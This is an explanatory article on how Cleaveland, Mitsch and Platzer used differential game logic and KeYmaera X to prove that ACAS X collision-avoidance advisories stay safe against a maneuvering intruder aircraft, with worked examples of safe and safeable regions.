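# Proving aircraft collision avoidance safe against a maneuvering intruder: the ACAS X games of Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer

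## ACAS X and the earlier proof for an intruder flying straight

ACAS X is an airborne collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, advises the pilot to change or hold her vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to succeed TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. TCAS dates from the 1970s, and US rules generally require it on large airliners. Since 2015, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University and their partners have worked on mathematical proofs that such advice keeps aircraft apart. Their early proofs covered only encounters in which the other aircraft flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) drops that restriction and lets the other aircraft maneuver within limits.

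Onboard systems of this kind are a last resort, since pilots and air traffic controllers settle nearly all conflicts well before two aircraft get close. They do not always prevent a collision. In 2002 two airplanes collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, although both carried TCAS and both crews had received its instructions. Air traffic control had given advice that conflicted with those instructions.

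The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in January 2026 that ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, was not yet in operation, although its technical standards had been complete since 2018 and European regulators had accepted them in March 2025. No US rule required operators to switch, and three weeks after its report the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to write one for both new and existing aircraft.

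### Advisories and the score table

The aircraft that receives the advice is the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder. The advice is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which occurs when the two come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. These distances are the radius and half-height of an imaginary hockey puck centered on the ownship, so an NMAC means that the intruder is inside the puck.

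For most of a flight ACAS X stays quiet, a state its designers call "clear of conflict". Otherwise it issues one of 16 advisories, by a voice message and on a display. They all concern vertical speed, and none asks for a turn. (A further advisory exists for encounters with several intruders at once, which the proofs leave out.) Two quantities are enough to describe any of the 16: a direction w, which is +1 for up and −1 for down, and a target vertical speed v_lo. Three examples show the range:

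| Advisory | Meaning | w | v_lo (ft/min) | Pilot's minimum acceleration | Pilot's maximum delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DND | Do not descend | +1 | 0 | g/4 | 5 s |
| CL1500 | Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | +1 | +1,500 | g/4 | 5 s |
| SCL2500 | Strengthen the climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | +1 | +2,500 | g/3 | 3 s |

DND has an upward direction even though a pilot in level flight can comply by doing nothing. The targets are minimums, so a pilot told CL1500 may climb at 3,000 ft/min and still comply. The last two columns list assumptions about pilots that come from the design of ACAS X, and g is the acceleration of gravity. At g/4, an aircraft in level flight takes about three seconds to reach a climb of 1,500 ft/min once the pilot has begun to respond.

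ACAS X chooses the pilot's advisory using a large table that its designers computed in advance. The table gives a score for each possible action based on the state of the encounter, including the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the previous advisory. The scores come from a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state are known and depend only on the current state and the action. The model assigns a large negative value to an NMAC and a small negative value to issuing an advisory. The designers used dynamic programming, which computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, to find the expected value of each action over all possible futures. In flight, the actual state usually falls between the table's grid points, so ACAS X interpolates between neighboring scores. It then applies some further heuristics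 and selects the action with the highest score.

This is a sensible way to build an alerting system, because pilots will not accept one that gives too many needless alarms. The resulting policy is the best on average for the penalties and probabilities the designers put in, but it gives no assurance about any particular encounter. A small chance of an NMAC can be outweighed by the penalty for disturbing the pilot, and the calculation treats continuous motion as a series of jumps on a grid. Engineers have also simulated large numbers of encounters, some of them taken from recorded flights. Simulation can include details that no tractable proof could, but it covers only finitely many of the infinitely many possible encounters.

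### Proving regions instead of the table

The table is too large for a direct proof. Its core defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions in a five-dimensional space, and Cleaveland and colleagues estimate that a proof would have to consider half a trillion cases or more.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, avoided this problem by setting the table aside. For a given advisory, they worked out the safe region, which is the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents every NMAC, however the pilot chooses to comply. For CL1500, the intruder roughly has to stay below or to the side of a puck that travels along the path of the slowest-climbing compliant pilot, who accelerates at exactly g/4 and then climbs at exactly 1,500 ft/min. A pilot who accelerates harder or climbs faster will be higher still.

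Once the region is proved correct, one can judge an advisory by evaluating a formula at the current state instead of tracing the future of the encounter. The formula keeps the puck's dimensions, the accelerations and the target speeds as symbols, so a revised table or a new advisory of the same form does not need a new proof. The team then compared its regions with a working version of the real table and found states where the two disagreed.

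The article appeared online in October 2016 and in the journal's 2017 volume. It extends a 2015 conference paper. Stefan Mitsch, who later co-wrote the games paper with Cleaveland and Platzer, joined the team for the longer version.

What the team proved is a statement about a hybrid system, meaning a model that mixes discrete decisions with continuous motion. An encounter between aircraft has both: an advisory changes in an instant, while altitude changes smoothly according to differential equations. The simplest of the team's models repeats three steps any number of times:

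1. ACAS X either keeps the current advisory or issues a new one, provided that the present state lies in the new advisory's safe region.
2. The pilot picks a vertical acceleration a.
3. The aircraft fly on for some length of time, following the equations r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v and v′ = a.

Here r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, r_v their horizontal closing speed, h the intruder's height above the ownship, and v the ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder. A prime marks a rate of change. The motion in the third step may continue only while the pilot is complying, which means that either w·v ≥ w·v_lo (she has reached the target) or w·a ≥ a_lo (she is accelerating toward it at the required minimum a_lo or more).

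The theorem is that if an encounter begins inside the safe region of the initial advisory, the aircraft stay more than 500 ft apart horizontally or more than 100 ft apart vertically in every possible run of these steps. This covers all sequences of permitted advisories, all compliant accelerations and all durations.

Testing individual runs can't establish this, so the team used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems written in differential dynamic logic. A theorem prover is a program that accepts a proof only when each step follows from fixed logical rules. The user has to find a loop invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every round of the loop preserves. In this model, the invariant is that the state lies in the safe region. If every round that begins in the region also ends in it, the state is still there after any number of rounds, and since no state in the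 region is an NMAC, none ever occurs.

The prover reduces such claims to questions about inequalities between real numbers, which the team settled with an algorithm in the commercial software Mathematica. The formulas had up to 18 variables, and the algorithm was far too slow to use on them directly, so simplifying the arithmetic took most of the effort. The result depends on Mathematica's answers as well as on the prover's own rules.

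### What the earlier proof assumed

Jeannin and colleagues' most important assumption is that the intruder's vertical speed stays fixed for the whole encounter. They also assume that the horizontal velocity between the two aircraft is fixed. Seen from above, both fly in straight lines. Only the ownship can maneuver, and only by changing its vertical speed.

The earlier proof relies in two places on the assumption that the intruder flies straight. One is the equation v′ = a. If the intruder's vertical speed never changes, a subtraction is enough to measure all heights from the intruder, and the only acceleration in the equation is the one the ownship's pilot chooses. If the intruder can also accelerate, the equation gains a second term that the pilot does not control.

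The geometry also depends on the intruder flying straight. Real encounters happen in three dimensions, but the three-step model has only distance and height, as if the aircraft were approaching head-on. To justify this, the team proved that straight tracks allow a reduction to the head-on case. Suppose the intruder's track, seen from the ownship, would pass it at a sideways distance of n ft. If n is more than 500, no NMAC is possible. If n is less, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a smaller puck, of radius √(500² − n²) ft. For example, a track that passes 300 ft to the side is equivalent to a head-on approach with a puck of radius 400 ft. The reduction works because n stays the same throughout, and a turn by the intruder would change it.

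An intruder may not keep flying straight. The team conceded that an aircraft with a high vertical speed may be more likely to level off than to keep climbing or descending. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories, as the NTSB describes, so an intruder whose pilot obeys will often be changing its vertical speed at the critical moment. A proof for straight flight does not cover that encounter, even though the intruder's maneuver would normally help avoid a collision.

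The three-step model assumes that the pilot responds at once. A more elaborate model gives her up to δ seconds to comply, during which she may accelerate up or down at any rate up to a limit a_d. The safe region has to allow for the worst case, in which she accelerates at the limit in the wrong direction for the whole delay. With a limit of g/2, which the team gives as the usual value, and a delay of five seconds, an aircraft in level flight that should be climbing could lose about 200 ft and be descending at some 4,800 ft/min before its pilot reacted. The team remarked that such behavior may be unrealistic. Allowing for it makes the theorem stronger but the safe region smaller.

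The same model also handles periods when no advisory is in force. ACAS X may display "clear of conflict" only if some advisory would still be safe after a further interval ε, the time before the system can next issue an advisory, plus the pilot's delay. Without that condition, the theorem would not cover the long stretches of an encounter in which the pilot has no instructions.

The designers of ACAS X had objected that requiring each advisory to be safe forever was too strict, since the system often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. In the part of the article that was new in 2016, the team responded with regions for safeable advisories, which are those that are safe or that a later advisory can still make safe. The theorem about these regions again assumes that the pilot complies immediately. So the article has a proof for slow pilots and a proof for follow-up advisories,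 but no theorem that covers a slow pilot who receives a follow-up advisory.

### The games paper

Rachel Cleaveland, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer studied the case of a maneuvering intruder. All three were at Carnegie Mellon at the time; Mitsch moved to DePaul University in September 2023. They released a preprint in June 2021, and *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems* published the paper as article 10 of volume 22, number 1. The article is dated October 2022, and the issue is dated January 2023.

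Two pilots who both want to stay clear can still both decide to climb, because each sees a different part of the situation and neither controls the other's choice. A hybrid system gives all the open choices to one side, so it cannot express that the ownship's pilot picks her maneuver for a purpose while the intruder's pilot does something she cannot predict. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer therefore replace the hybrid system with a hybrid game, in which two players choose independently, without assuming that the intruder wants to collide. They knew of no earlier use of such games for aircraft collision avoidance.

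Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer keep much of the earlier method. They still prove regions safe rather than the table, reuse the 2016 formula for some of those regions, and check the proofs in KeYmaera X. Their main claim is that a pilot whose advisory meets the paper's conditions always has a maneuver that prevents an NMAC when the intruder changes its vertical speed or closing speed within stated limits.

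## Dividing the decisions between the two aircraft

The claim that a pilot always has a maneuver that works, whatever the other aircraft does, means that some choice by one pilot is good against every choice by the other. The logic behind the earlier proof can express "some" and "every" separately. If α is a model of an encounter, the formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. Suppose that both aircraft can accelerate in α. In some runs the ownship's pilot flies straight at the intruder, so it is false that every run avoids an NMAC. In others the intruder's pilot levels off in time, so it is nearly always true that some run avoids one, but this doesn't show that the ownship's pilot can avoid an NMAC if the intruder does something else.

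Nesting the two forms expresses the mixed claim for a single exchange. In *Playing Hybrid Games with KeYmaera*, Quesel and Platzer (2012) used the example of a robot R in a factory F, where the factory may get in the robot's way. The formula [F]⟨R⟩safe means that the robot has a safe response to anything the factory does. If the factory then does something else, the robot needs a second response, and the formula becomes [F]⟨R⟩(safe ∧ [F]⟨R⟩safe). Each further exchange makes the formula longer, and nobody knows in advance how many exchanges two aircraft will have.

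### How dGL assigns a choice to a player

Differential game logic (dGL) handles any number of exchanges by adding one operator, the dual operator (…)^d, to the earlier logic. *Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) describes games between two players, Angel and Demon. Angel makes every choice in a game except those inside a dual operator, which Demon makes. Platzer compares the operator to turning a chessboard around so that the players swap sides. The formula [α]Q now means that Demon has a winning strategy, a way of making his choices that achieves Q whatever Angel does.

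In the ACAS X games, Demon is the ownship. Angel makes all the other decisions, so "the opponent" is a clearer name for her. The formula P → [α]Q means that the ownship can ensure Q from every state in which P is true. If α contains no dual operator, the ownship has no choices to make, and [α]Q again means that Q is true after every run of α.

The opponent need not be an enemy. Platzer distinguishes real competition, as in robot soccer, from competition that an analyst assumes to analyze the worst case, because one party does not know what the other will do. Aircraft separation is among his examples of the second kind.

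A proof must show that the ownship can win after both continuations when the opponent chooses between them, but after at least one when the ownship chooses. Platzer derives the rule for the ownship's choice from the definition of the dual operator in *Winning & Proving Hybrid Games*. An acceleration can take infinitely many values, so the proof must show that the ownship can win for every value when the opponent chooses the acceleration, and for at least one value when the ownship does.

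In dGL, a player who has to move but has no permitted move loses at once. From each state, exactly one player has a winning strategy, so if the ownship has none, the opponent can force an NMAC or leave the ownship without a permitted move.

### The general formula

Cleaveland and colleagues build all seven of their models on one pattern:

```
1   init ∧ R(r, h, v, w, v_lo)  →
2   [ ( (w, v_lo) := ∗ ;  ?R(r, h, v, w, v_lo) ;  advisory := (w, v_lo) ;
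3       ( a_o := ownship(advisory) ;  ?(−a_max ≤ a_o ≤ a_max) )^d ;
4       ( a_i := ∗ ;  ?(−c < a_i < c) ;
5         { r′ = −r_v,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a_o − a_i   &  EDC }
6       )∗
7     )∗ ]  ( |r| > r_p  ∨  |h| > h_p )
```

A semicolon means "and then", and x := ∗ lets a player give x any value. A question mark introduces a test that the player's choice must pass, and a star after a closing parenthesis allows any finite number of repetitions.

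Line 1 contains the starting conditions. The part labeled init requires, for example, that w is +1 or −1 and that the acceleration limits have the right relation to one another. R is a placeholder for the safe region, where the encounter must begin, and its formula differs from model to model.

The goal at the end of line 7 is that there is no NMAC, where r_p and h_p are the puck's radius and half-height. The players check this only when the game ends, but the opponent decides how long each stretch of motion lasts and how often the loops repeat, so she can end the game at any instant. The ownship therefore has to avoid an NMAC at every instant.

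The opponent picks the advisory (line 2), although ACAS X is on the ownship's side. The theorem therefore covers every advisory that passes the test R, and ACAS X may use its score table or any other method to select among them. This makes the region stricter, because the opponent may issue passing advisories in any order, including orders that no sensible designer would choose. The test also creates a loophole. If no advisory passed, the opponent would have no move, and the ownship would win without having avoided anything. The models in which an advisory has no time limit close this loophole by letting the opponent keep the current advisory without a new test.

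**The ownship's acceleration (line 3)** is the only choice in the pattern that belongs to the ownship. It must respect the aircraft's limit a_max, and the theorem requires only that one such value works. It can't require every value to work, because many accelerations within that limit lead to a collision with the intruder. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee safety for a pilot who chooses some other value, whereas the 2016 theorem covered every pilot who complied with the advisory.

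**The motion (line 5).** The only change to the earlier equations is the term a_i, the intruder's vertical acceleration; v is still the relative vertical speed. If both aircraft accelerate upward at the same rate, v′ is zero, so the ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder does not change. EDC stands for a condition that must stay true during the motion. The simpler models omit it, and the later ones use it to interrupt the motion when time runs out or v reaches a threshold.

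Cleaveland and colleagues use one relative speed instead of two absolute ones because every additional variable makes the arithmetic harder. Using the relative speed also lets them reuse safe regions from the models in which the intruder flies straight. The two accelerations have to stay separate because each must be controlled by only one player.

Using relative speed has a less obvious drawback. An advisory such as CL1500 gives the pilot an absolute target, but v_lo in the formula is relative, and the model converts between them only once, using the intruder's vertical speed when ACAS X issues the advisory. Suppose the intruder is climbing at 500 ft/min when the ownship's pilot receives CL1500, which makes the relative target 1,000 ft/min. If the intruder then steepens its climb to 1,500 ft/min, a pilot who holds 1,500 ft/min still complies with the advisory she heard but no longer gains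 height on the intruder. She would have to climb at 2,500 ft/min to keep to the relative target. The pilot in the theorem therefore has to watch how fast the vertical gap is changing as well as her own climb rate. Cleaveland and colleagues consider this reasonable because the ownship has access to the intruder's position and velocity.

Each repetition of the outer loop (line 7) brings a new advisory and a new choice of a_o. The opponent decides how many times the loop repeats, so the theorem covers encounters with any number of advisories.

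### How much freedom the intruder has

The ownship chooses a_o on line 3 before the intruder chooses a_i on line 4. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so no pilot could follow a strategy that depended on a_i. In dGL games, both players have perfect information about everything that has happened so far, so the intruder must choose a_i after the ownship moves to keep it hidden. Even if the ownship knows the intruder's previous acceleration, the intruder may change it immediately.

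The inner loop (lines 4 to 6) then lets the intruder change a_i any number of times, with a stretch of flight after each change, while the ownship keeps its acceleration. Between changes a_i is constant. This is hardly a restriction, because a series of short constant accelerations can approximate a smoothly varying one as closely as desired. The opponent decides when the inner loop ends, so the ownship needs an acceleration that works whatever the intruder does and however long the loop runs. A pilot who could watch and respond might need only a gentler maneuver. Some of the later models allow this by letting the pilot choose a_o again when v reaches a threshold.

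The intruder must accelerate at less than c, whether up or down. Without such a bound, safety could not be proved, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more maneuverable aircraft. In the simplest model with a vertically maneuvering intruder, the starting conditions include a_max ≥ a_lo + c, where a_lo is the minimum acceleration that the advisory requires. The ownship must be able to cancel the intruder's strongest acceleration and still have a_lo left. The theorem therefore applies only to intruders whose limits the ownship knows, and Cleaveland and colleagues argue that the intruder's aircraft type would provide those limits. They leave c as a symbol, so its value can differ between encounters.

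In a separate model for horizontal maneuvers, the intruder controls the closing speed r_v instead of a_i, and can reset it any number of times to any value between 0 and a maximum v_max. This represents both turns and changes of ground speed. It gives the intruder more freedom than a real aircraft has, because r_v can jump from 0 to v_max instantly. The intruder can also hold its distance indefinitely by setting r_v to 0. But r_v can't be negative, so an intruder that has passed the ownship can't turn around and chase it. Cleaveland and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity, and it also rules out an intruder that climbs or descends in a spiral. The intruder's vertical speed is constant in this model, as it was in the earlier proof.

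### Giving a choice to the wrong player

Misplacing a dual operator changes what a theorem means, and the prover gives no warning. If a_o were outside the operator, the opponent would choose it, and the formula would require every acceleration within the aircraft's limits to be safe. Not every such acceleration is safe, so in this case the proof would fail and reveal the mistake.

Giving the ownship too much control is worse, because it makes the proof easier. If the ownship chose the advisory on line 2, it could win with one good advisory, and the theorem would hold even if most of the advisories that pass the test led to an NMAC. The theorem would show that ACAS X could give good advice, but it would not cover the advice ACAS X actually gives. Swapping lines 3 and 4 would be a similar mistake, because the ownship could then choose a_o to suit an acceleration that its equipment does not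 measure.

*Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements* (Platzer, 2024) gives an example with a car that must not pass a point m. The car is at position x with speed v, and its driver can either accelerate or brake with deceleration b. If the driver makes that choice and the opponent decides how long the car then keeps moving, the driver can win when v² ≤ 2b(m − x), meaning there is still room to brake. At 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. If the roles are swapped, the opponent chooses whether the car accelerates or brakes, and the driver chooses the duration. The driver can then win at any speed, from any position not already past m, by choosing a duration of zero. Both formulas are provable, but the second is not a useful model of driving. If Cleaveland and colleagues had put line 5 inside the dual operator, the ownship could have won every encounter the same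 way, by choosing a duration that ended before the aircraft met.

Someone who knows aircraft therefore has to check that the model assigns each decision to the right aircraft. KeYmaera X proves that the formula is true, but not that it describes the encounter correctly.

### Earlier game models

*Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management* (Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry, 1998) combined hybrid systems with games to study conflicts between aircraft. Taken literally, the belief of Cleaveland and colleagues, 24 years later, that nobody had applied hybrid games to aircraft collision avoidance before them is hard to reconcile with this paper. Tomlin and colleagues were interested in Free Flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes, which would require aircraft to resolve conflicts among themselves more often. They modeled a maneuver as a hybrid system with modes such as "cruise", "left",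 "straight" and "right". Within a mode, they treated the encounter as a two-person zero-sum game. Aircraft 1 controls its own motion, and aircraft 2 is a disturbance that can take any action within known limits, including the worst one for aircraft 1.

Tomlin and her co-authors analyzed an equation for the value of this game to find the unsafe states, from which aircraft 2 can come within five miles of aircraft 1 whatever aircraft 1 does. In one version, both aircraft hold their headings and vary only their speeds. Aircraft 1's best policy is then to fly as slowly as it can when aircraft 2 is ahead and as fast as it can when aircraft 2 is behind.

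This is a game about keeping aircraft apart, played on a hybrid system. Platzer's 2014 article lists it among earlier work on hybrid games. Cleaveland and colleagues discuss research by Tomlin, but they describe it as a use of hybrid systems.

In the 1998 maneuver, both aircraft change heading at the same moment, according to a shared script, and compete only through their continuous motion within each mode. In the ACAS X games, the players compete through separate decisions, which determine how the aircraft move until the next decision. Tomlin and colleagues also designed their own horizontal maneuvers, whereas the ACAS X games take the system's vertical advisories as given. Their team computed the unsafe sets by mathematical analysis, without a theorem prover, and noted that their equation may not have smooth solutions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer were still probably the first to prove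 aircraft collision avoidance safe in a logic of hybrid games with a machine-checked proof.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer knew of only one earlier case study in verifying hybrid games, the factory robot. Quesel and Platzer used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that the robot can stay safe and reach its goal while the factory acts independently. In their logic, the player in charge of a loop had to announce the number of rounds before the first one began, whereas in dGL that player can stop after any round without notice. The difference would matter for aircraft because an opponent who had to announce the number of advisories in advance would tell the ownship's pilot something that no pilot in a real encounter knows.

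## Finding safe advisories and a strategy for the pilot

The general formula does not specify the test R. For each model, Cleaveland and colleagues need a condition on the current positions and speeds that guarantees that the pilot has a way to avoid an NMAC. As in the 2016 proof, they derive it from the flight path of a pilot who does the least that her advisory permits.

### The nominal trajectory

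Suppose a pilot receives an upward advisory while her vertical speed v is still below the target v_lo. If she complies as weakly as possible, she accelerates upward at exactly a_lo until she reaches v_lo and then holds that speed. This path is the nominal trajectory. Its height after t seconds, measured from where she started, is

```
h_n(t) = v·t + (a_lo/2)·t²                  while t < (v_lo − v)/a_lo
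h_n(t) = v_lo·t − (v_lo − v)²/(2·a_lo)      after that
```

The path is a parabola followed by a straight line. The term subtracted in the second line of the formula is the height the pilot loses by spending the first seconds below the target speed. If she is already climbing faster than v_lo, there is no parabola and the line h_n = v_lo·t starts at once, because the advisory allows her to slow her climb to v_lo. Downward advisories give the mirror image.

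Since all speeds and heights are relative to the intruder, an intruder that flies straight stays at the height h where it began, while the horizontal distance r shrinks by r_v every second. Definition 3.1 calls the advisory safe if

```
for every t ≥ 0:    |r − r_v·t| > r_p    or    w·(h_n(t) − h) > h_p
```

At each future moment, the intruder must be more than 500 ft to the side of the nominal position or more than 100 ft below it. For a downward advisory, the factor w changes "below" to "above".

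Model 1 uses this region against an intruder that flies straight. The pilot's winning strategy is to follow the nominal trajectory, accelerating at w·a_lo until she reaches the target and then at 0. The opponent may let the motion continue after she reaches the target, so that she keeps accelerating, but this only adds separation. The region is a loop invariant because a new nominal trajectory started from any later point of her flight never falls below the rest of the old one. This strategy avoids every NMAC (Theorem 3.2).

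### An example with CL1500

The numbers in this example are calculated from Definition 3.1 and do not come from the paper. Two aircraft fly level at the same altitude and close at 800 ft/s (about 470 knots). The ownship's pilot receives CL1500. The intruder is level, so the relative target is 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s), and a_lo is g/4 (about 8.04 ft/s²).

1. The pilot reaches 25 ft/s after 25/8.04 ≈ 3.1 s. By then she has gained about 39 ft.
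2. The other 61 ft take about 2.4 s at 25 ft/s, so she has 100 ft of separation after about 5.6 s (5.55 s before rounding).
3. The intruder covers about 4,440 ft in that time and must still be more than 500 ft away at the end of it.

CL1500 is therefore safe if the intruder is more than about 4,940 ft away. At 3,000 ft it would fail the test, because the intruder would come within 500 ft horizontally after 3.1 s, when the ownship had climbed only 39 ft.

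Checking "every t" directly is slow. Jeannin and colleagues derived an equivalent formula without that phrase by following the corner or edge of the puck that comes closest to the intruder. In this example it reduces to one inequality:

```
r  >  r_p + (r_v/v_lo) · ( h_p + v_lo²/(2·a_lo) )  ≈  500 + 32 · 139  ≈  4,940 ft
```

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) explains why both versions are useful. The version with "every t" expresses the intention clearly and simplifies the proof, but it is too inefficient for an aircraft's computer, which can evaluate the explicit version quickly.

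### An intruder that climbs or descends

In Model 2 the intruder may accelerate vertically at any rate below c. If the ownship's pilot still accelerated at a_lo, an intruder climbing after her could reduce their relative acceleration to almost a_lo − c, and she would fall below the nominal trajectory. The strategy in Theorem 4.1 adds c to everything she does:

- while she is short of the relative target, she accelerates at w·(a_lo + c);
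- once she has reached it, she accelerates at w·c.

In the first case, the gap between the aircraft widens with an acceleration of at least a_lo whatever the intruder does. In the second, the relative speed cannot fall back below the target, because w·c outweighs any maneuver the intruder can make. Cleaveland and colleagues had to prove this as a separate invariant of the intruder's loop.

The formula for the safe region is unchanged, because it contains only relative quantities and the ownship still stays on or above the nominal trajectory relative to the intruder. The bound c appears only in the condition that the ownship must be able to accelerate at a_lo + c. So CL1500 is still safe from about 4,940 ft in the example, but the pilot has to accelerate harder, at 0.35g when c = g/10. If the intruder accelerates upward at its limit, after 3.1 s she is climbing at 2,100 ft/min and the intruder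 at 600 ft/min, which leaves the required difference of 1,500 ft/min.

The strategy can make the pilot climb faster than turns out to be necessary when the intruder doesn't maneuver. If she keeps accelerating at g/10 after reaching the target, her climb rate increases by about 190 ft/min every second, even if the intruder is flying level. In this model she can't safely do less, because she has to commit to an acceleration in advance.

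### An intruder that changes its closing speed

In Model 3, where the intruder controls the closing speed r_v, the pilot uses the same strategy as in Model 1, but the region has to change. Definition 5.1 requires the condition to hold for every closing speed from 0 to v_max as well as for every t.

The definition considers only constant closing speeds, although the intruder may change its speed any number of times. Constant speeds are enough because the distance the intruder covers in t seconds depends only on its average speed over that time, which also lies between 0 and v_max.

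For CL1500, fast intruders are the dangerous ones. If the intruder is closing at 400 ft/s but could speed up to 800 ft/s, the safe distance is still about 4,940 ft, compared with about 2,720 ft if it stayed at 400 ft/s.

For many milder advisories, a slow intruder is more dangerous than a fast one. DND500 allows the pilot to descend at up to 500 ft/min, so w is +1 and v_lo is −500 ft/min. Suppose both aircraft are level and the intruder is 300 ft below and 5,000 ft ahead. A pilot who descends at 500 ft/min keeps at least 100 ft of vertical separation for 24 s. At a constant 800 ft/s, the intruder is past the puck in under 7 s, so the advisory counts as safe under the earlier region. At 200 ft/s, the intruder is within 500 ft horizontally from 22.5 to 27.5 s, and the vertical separation falls below 100 ft during that time.

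The same thing happens whenever w·v_lo is negative. The nominal trajectory eventually moves toward the intruder's altitude and beyond it, and from some time on it no longer provides vertical separation. At any later time t that is also at least r/v_max, an intruder that has closed at speed r/t, which is within its limits, is at zero horizontal distance from the ownship's nominal position, so both halves of the condition fail. An advisory with w·v_lo < 0 can therefore never satisfy the condition while the intruder is still ahead, however far away it is.

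Against an intruder in level flight, this rules out six of the 16 advisories, those that limit a climb or descent to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 ft/min. It can also rule out stronger advisories, because v_lo is relative to the intruder's vertical speed. If the intruder is climbing at 2,000 ft/min, for example, CL1500 has a relative target of −500 ft/min. The exclusion is stricter than the game requires. In the DND500 example, the pilot could stay level and keep her 300 ft of separation forever, but the region is based on the weakest response the advisory permits.

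### Why permanent safety is too strict

In Models 1 to 3, an advisory has to remain safe even if the pilot never receives another, because the opponent may leave it in force for any length of time. For two level aircraft at the same altitude, DND ("do not descend") is unsafe at every distance, since a pilot who follows it may never gain any height on the intruder. In this case, any safe upward advisory must tell the pilot to climb.

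This conflicts with the way ACAS X starts mildly and strengthens its advice later. A system that followed the permanent test would have to give strong advisories early and often, and Cleaveland and colleagues warn that pilots might then ignore it. In a 2016 comparison with the real table, Jeannin and colleagues found about 15 billion states in which the table's advisory failed the permanent test although another advisory would have passed. When they allowed for later corrections, the number fell to between 32 million and 900 million, depending on the assumptions about pilots.

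### Building the safeable region

An advisory is safeable if it avoids an NMAC for a time ε and a follow-up advisory can then keep the aircraft apart indefinitely. The follow-up may reverse the first advisory's direction or keep it, usually with a stronger target.

Testing a reversal requires knowing how far the ownship may have gone in the first direction, because a pilot who climbs much harder than necessary is a problem if ACAS X then tells her to descend. Model 4 therefore adds upper limits on her response, a_up for acceleration and v_up for vertical speed, with usual values of g/2 and 10,000 ft/min. A second nominal trajectory accelerates at a_up until it reaches v_up and then holds that speed. If she is already above v_up, it holds her present speed, since a pilot who has just been told to climb is unlikely to slow her climb.

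The ownship stays between the lower and the upper path. For an upward advisory, it is out of danger up to time ε if one of two conditions is true throughout:

- the intruder is to the side of the lower path's puck or below it;
- the intruder is to the side of the upper path's puck or above it.

This is the two-sided region of Definition 6.2. Model 4 uses it for an intruder that flies straight, and Model 5 uses it for one that maneuvers vertically. Neither model is useful alone, because the time limit brings back the loophole in the advisory test. If no new advisory passes the test when ε runs out, the ownship "wins" even if a collision is seconds away.

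Definition 8.1 removes this gap by testing what comes next:

```
safeable  =   ( the lower path is clear up to ε, and from its end point
                some advisory in direction  w  is safe indefinitely )
         or   ( the upper path is clear up to ε, and from its end point
                some advisory in direction −w  is safe indefinitely )
```

"Safe indefinitely" refers to the region from Definition 3.1, moved to the position and speed at the end of the path. For a strengthened climb, the lowest end point is the hardest case, so a follow-up that works from there also works from any higher end point. For a reversal, the highest end point is the hardest case.

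This illustration, also not from the paper, again has two level aircraft at the same altitude closing at 800 ft/s. They are now 8,000 ft apart, and ε is 3 s. DND is not safe, but after 3 s a pilot on the lower path is still level and the intruder is 5,600 ft away, more than the 4,940 ft that CL1500 needs. DND is therefore safeable, and remains so down to a separation of about 7,340 ft. A reversal would be much harder to fly, because after 3 s a pilot on the upper path would be 72 ft higher and climbing at 2,900 ft/min.

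Jeannin and colleagues point out that a region built this way rejects some correctable advisories, because it requires a single direction of follow-up to work for every path the pilot might take in the first ε seconds. In practice, ACAS X chooses the follow-up later, once her path is known, and could send her down if she has taken a low path or up if she has taken a high one.

In another respect the games paper's definition is permissive, because it allows any number as the follow-up's target, whereas the strongest ACAS X advisories have a target of 2,500 ft/min. The 2016 version took the follow-up targets as inputs, so an engineer could enter the strongest ones available. Anyone applying the newer region to the actual system would need to restrict the target in the same way.

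### The strategy in Model 7

Model 6 combines the safeable region with an intruder that flies straight. Model 7 lets the intruder accelerate vertically at up to c and is the most general of the vertical models. Theorem 9.1 gives the pilot this strategy:

| Ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder | Acceleration a_o |
|---|---|
| Short of the target (w·v ≤ w·v_lo) | w·(a_lo + c) |
| Between the target and the upper limit | 0 |
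| At or beyond the upper limit (w·v ≥ w·v_up) | −w·c |

The first row is the same as in Model 2. In the middle row, the pilot holds her vertical speed. Cleaveland and colleagues chose zero acceleration here to keep the proof simple, but for an upward advisory any acceleration up to a_up − c would also work. In the last row, she accelerates downward at c so that she doesn't climb away too fast for a possible reversal. This cancels the increase in relative speed from the intruder, which may accelerate downward at almost c.

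The model also requires a_up > a_lo + 2c. If the pilot accelerates upward at a_lo + c while the intruder accelerates downward at nearly c, their relative acceleration is nearly a_lo + 2c, and this must not take the pilot above the upper path. With a_lo = g/4 and a_up = g/2, c must be less than g/8. A larger a_up would allow a more agile intruder, but it would also raise the upper path and make reversals harder to justify.

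The middle row is gentler than the constant w·c of Model 2 because the pilot can rely on a warning. With a_o = 0, the intruder can push the relative speed down to v_lo or up to v_up, and the pilot has to change her acceleration as soon as it reaches either threshold. The model represents the warning by splitting the motion at these thresholds, so that no stretch of flight can continue past one. The strategy depends on the pilot getting a turn at the threshold, but in the game as printed, the intruder's innermost loop could start another stretch before her next turn.

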